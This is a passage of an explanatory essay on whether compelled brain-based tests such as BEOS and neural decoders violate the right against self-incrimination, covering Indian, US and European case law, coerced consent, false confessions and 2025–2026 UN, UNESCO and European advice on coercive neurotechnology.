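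The Supreme Court confirmed the ban in *Amlesh Kumar v. State of Bihar* (2025), when it overturned a high court order that had accepted a police plan to give narcoanalysis to all the accused in a case. It also held that suspects have no absolute right to demand such a test for themselves.

It is doubtful that consent given in custody means much. Forensic investigators told reporters in 2008 that many suspects agreed to BEOS because they assumed it would spare them an aggressive interrogation. A magistrate can confirm that a suspect agreed, but it is much harder to establish what the suspect expected to happen if they refused. Geneva Academy's *Neurotechnologies and the Prevention of Torture* (2026) calls for consent procedures that take coercive settings into account.

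The technical limits of brain decoding make investigators more likely to pressure people into cooperating. Officers can hold someone down for a blood test, but a person who thrashes in a scanner or refuses to attend to the stimuli gives them little to decode. An investigator who wants a usable recording therefore needs the person's cooperation, and threats are one way to get it.

### Is a brain recording like blood or like testimony?

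Many legal systems let police take evidence from a suspect's body but not from their mind. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the US Supreme Court held that taking blood from a driver against his will did not violate his right against self-incrimination, because blood was physical evidence, not testimony. India's Supreme Court had reached a similar conclusion about fingerprints and handwriting samples in 1961. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), distinguished statements from material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as blood and breath.

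A brain recording resembles both physical evidence and testimony. Recording EEG hurts less than drawing blood. The suspect doesn't have to speak, and a P300 brain response, like a pulse, is not a deliberate statement. Brain recordings can be highly revealing, but so can blood, since DNA can place a person at the scene of a murder.

Another argument for allowing compelled brain tests relies on one traditional reason for the right to silence. Without that right, a guilty person under oath would have to choose between confessing, lying and being punished for refusing to answer. A test that reads an involuntary response does not force this choice. If preventing it were the right's only purpose, the right would not cover such a test.

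On the other side, BEOS is useful to investigators only because of what the suspect remembers. Reading "I bought arsenic" to someone and measuring whether they recall doing so is a way of asking whether they bought arsenic. The response exists only because the investigator read the statement out, whereas the alcohol in the suspect's blood in *Schmerber* was there before anyone asked for a sample. The judges in that case foresaw the problem. They remarked that lie detector tests may be meant to elicit responses that are "essentially testimonial", even though the machine measures only the body.

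The argument about choice can also be used against compulsion. A suspect under questioning can at least stay silent. If the law protected that suspect but not one whose brain responds involuntarily, it would give the least protection to the person with the least control. This seems to me the weakest point in the case for compulsion, and India's Supreme Court refused to admit even the results of voluntary tests for a similar reason.

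Whether a compelled brain test is more like a blood test or like questioning depends on what investigators want to learn. An EEG that checks for epilepsy or matches a recording to a known person resembles a blood test, because it does not draw on what the person knows or thinks. A test for memories of a crime and a decoder that turns inner speech into text both resemble questioning. Decoding what someone is looking at is harder to classify, because it reveals a mental state that an observer could often work out by following the person's gaze.

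The right against self-incrimination may not protect old brain recordings, because it restricts what the state can force a person to do, and someone who wore a headset to play a game did so freely. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that the right did not protect the contents of tax papers that nobody had been compelled to write. Prosecutors could argue that the same applies to recordings they obtain from a headset company. If courts agreed, a defendant would have to rely on privacy rights and the rules on searches.

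### How an unreliable test can still do harm

An inaccurate test can produce a confession if the suspect believes it works. Lokaneeta interviewed police, forensic psychologists, lawyers and activists in five Indian cities, and concluded that forensic laboratories had become "yet another site of confessions". Suspects confessed because they feared the machines, the drugs or the experts, not because the tests worked. An innocent person may also confess after hearing that a computer has found a memory of the crime, particularly if they are exhausted and starting to doubt their own memory.

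False positives are a particular danger with BEOS because, by the time police use it, a suspect may have spent days listening to the accusation and picturing it. The software would have to distinguish those recent, vivid memories from memories of committing the crime. Lokaneeta adds that investigators who concentrate on such tests stop looking for other evidence that might have corrected the mistake.

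An investigator may also treat resistance as a sign of guilt. In the polygraph study described earlier, about 68% of guilty participants and 46% of innocent ones reported trying countermeasures. At those rates, detecting resistance would raise a 50% probability of guilt only to 60%, and a 10% probability to 14%. Innocent people might resist less often in real investigations, but an examiner also has to distinguish deliberate resistance from fidgeting, fear or a wandering mind, and mistakes weaken the inference.

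Refusing the test carries a similar risk. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) reports that some suspects in India ask for BEOS to try to clear their names. As more suspects do this, refusing looks more suspicious, even though the law allows them to refuse.

### The UN report and other international advice

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, devoted a report to these problems in 2026. *Human rights in the administration of justice* (A/81/351) is dated 27 August, drew press coverage on 8 October and went before a committee of the General Assembly a week later. Guterres accepts that neurotechnology may have benefits in justice systems, but finds significant risks in its spread from clinics to investigations, courts and prisons. According to Inside BCI, he asks states to prohibit compulsory or coercive use of:

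- brain-based lie detection
- applications that make predictions about people
- decoders that claim to read thoughts, intentions or memories
- neuromodulation, which alters brain activity
- arbitrary or unlawful monitoring of people's mental activity

The word "claim" means that a state could not defend a compulsory test by arguing that the test does not read thoughts. Guterres also wants courts to exclude neural data obtained through torture or ill-treatment, or in violation of freedom of thought.

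He proposes stricter conditions for voluntary tests than Selvi does. Consent should be revocable, the person should have an independent lawyer of their choice, and courts should examine any claim of consent under the strictest standards of proof. Independent scientists should also validate the method before its results reach a court, a condition that would be hard for BEOS to meet.

According to the University of Ottawa's *UN report cites Professor Jennifer Chandler’s research on neuroscientific evidence in law*, Guterres notes in his report that Canadian judges have considered brain evidence in criminal and civil cases without treating it as decisive. He does not propose keeping all such evidence out of court.

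The report also covers recordings made outside police investigations. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) reports that governments could obtain data from gaming or wellness headsets, or parties could introduce it in legal proceedings, without recognising how sensitive it is. Guterres therefore asks states to limit the sale, storage and reuse of neural data, and to press companies to check how their products affect human rights. The warning is reasonable even though current headsets reveal little about a person's thoughts, because a prosecutor could present a doubtful inference from such a recording and a court with no expertise in EEG might believe it.

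UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It emphasises explicit consent and freedom of thought, principles that count against forced testing, but it covers all neurotechnology, including medicine and consumer products. UN News (2025) reported that medical uses were already strictly regulated and that the concern was mainly about other uses.

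In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* (September 2026), the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, argues that rules about individuals' data are not enough to govern the combined systems of devices, cloud services and AI models that collect and reuse brain data. The group leaves familiar concerns such as privacy and mental integrity largely to earlier reports. Its argument bears indirectly on coercion, because police who could use a commercial system of this kind would not need to build a decoder or recruit volunteers to train it.

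The Australian Human Rights Commission has proposed the most cautious policy, a moratorium on neurotechnology in criminal justice until the country's law reform body has held an inquiry.

None of this advice is binding. Guterres's recommendations carry no timetable, a UNESCO recommendation does not create treaty obligations, and the Commission can disregard its ethics advisers. Selvi does bind police and courts in India. Elsewhere, the firmest international protection is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that most countries have joined. It protects freedom of thought and bars states from compelling accused people to testify against themselves or confess. It does not mention brain recordings, so national courts still have to decide whether taking one by force counts as compelling testimony.
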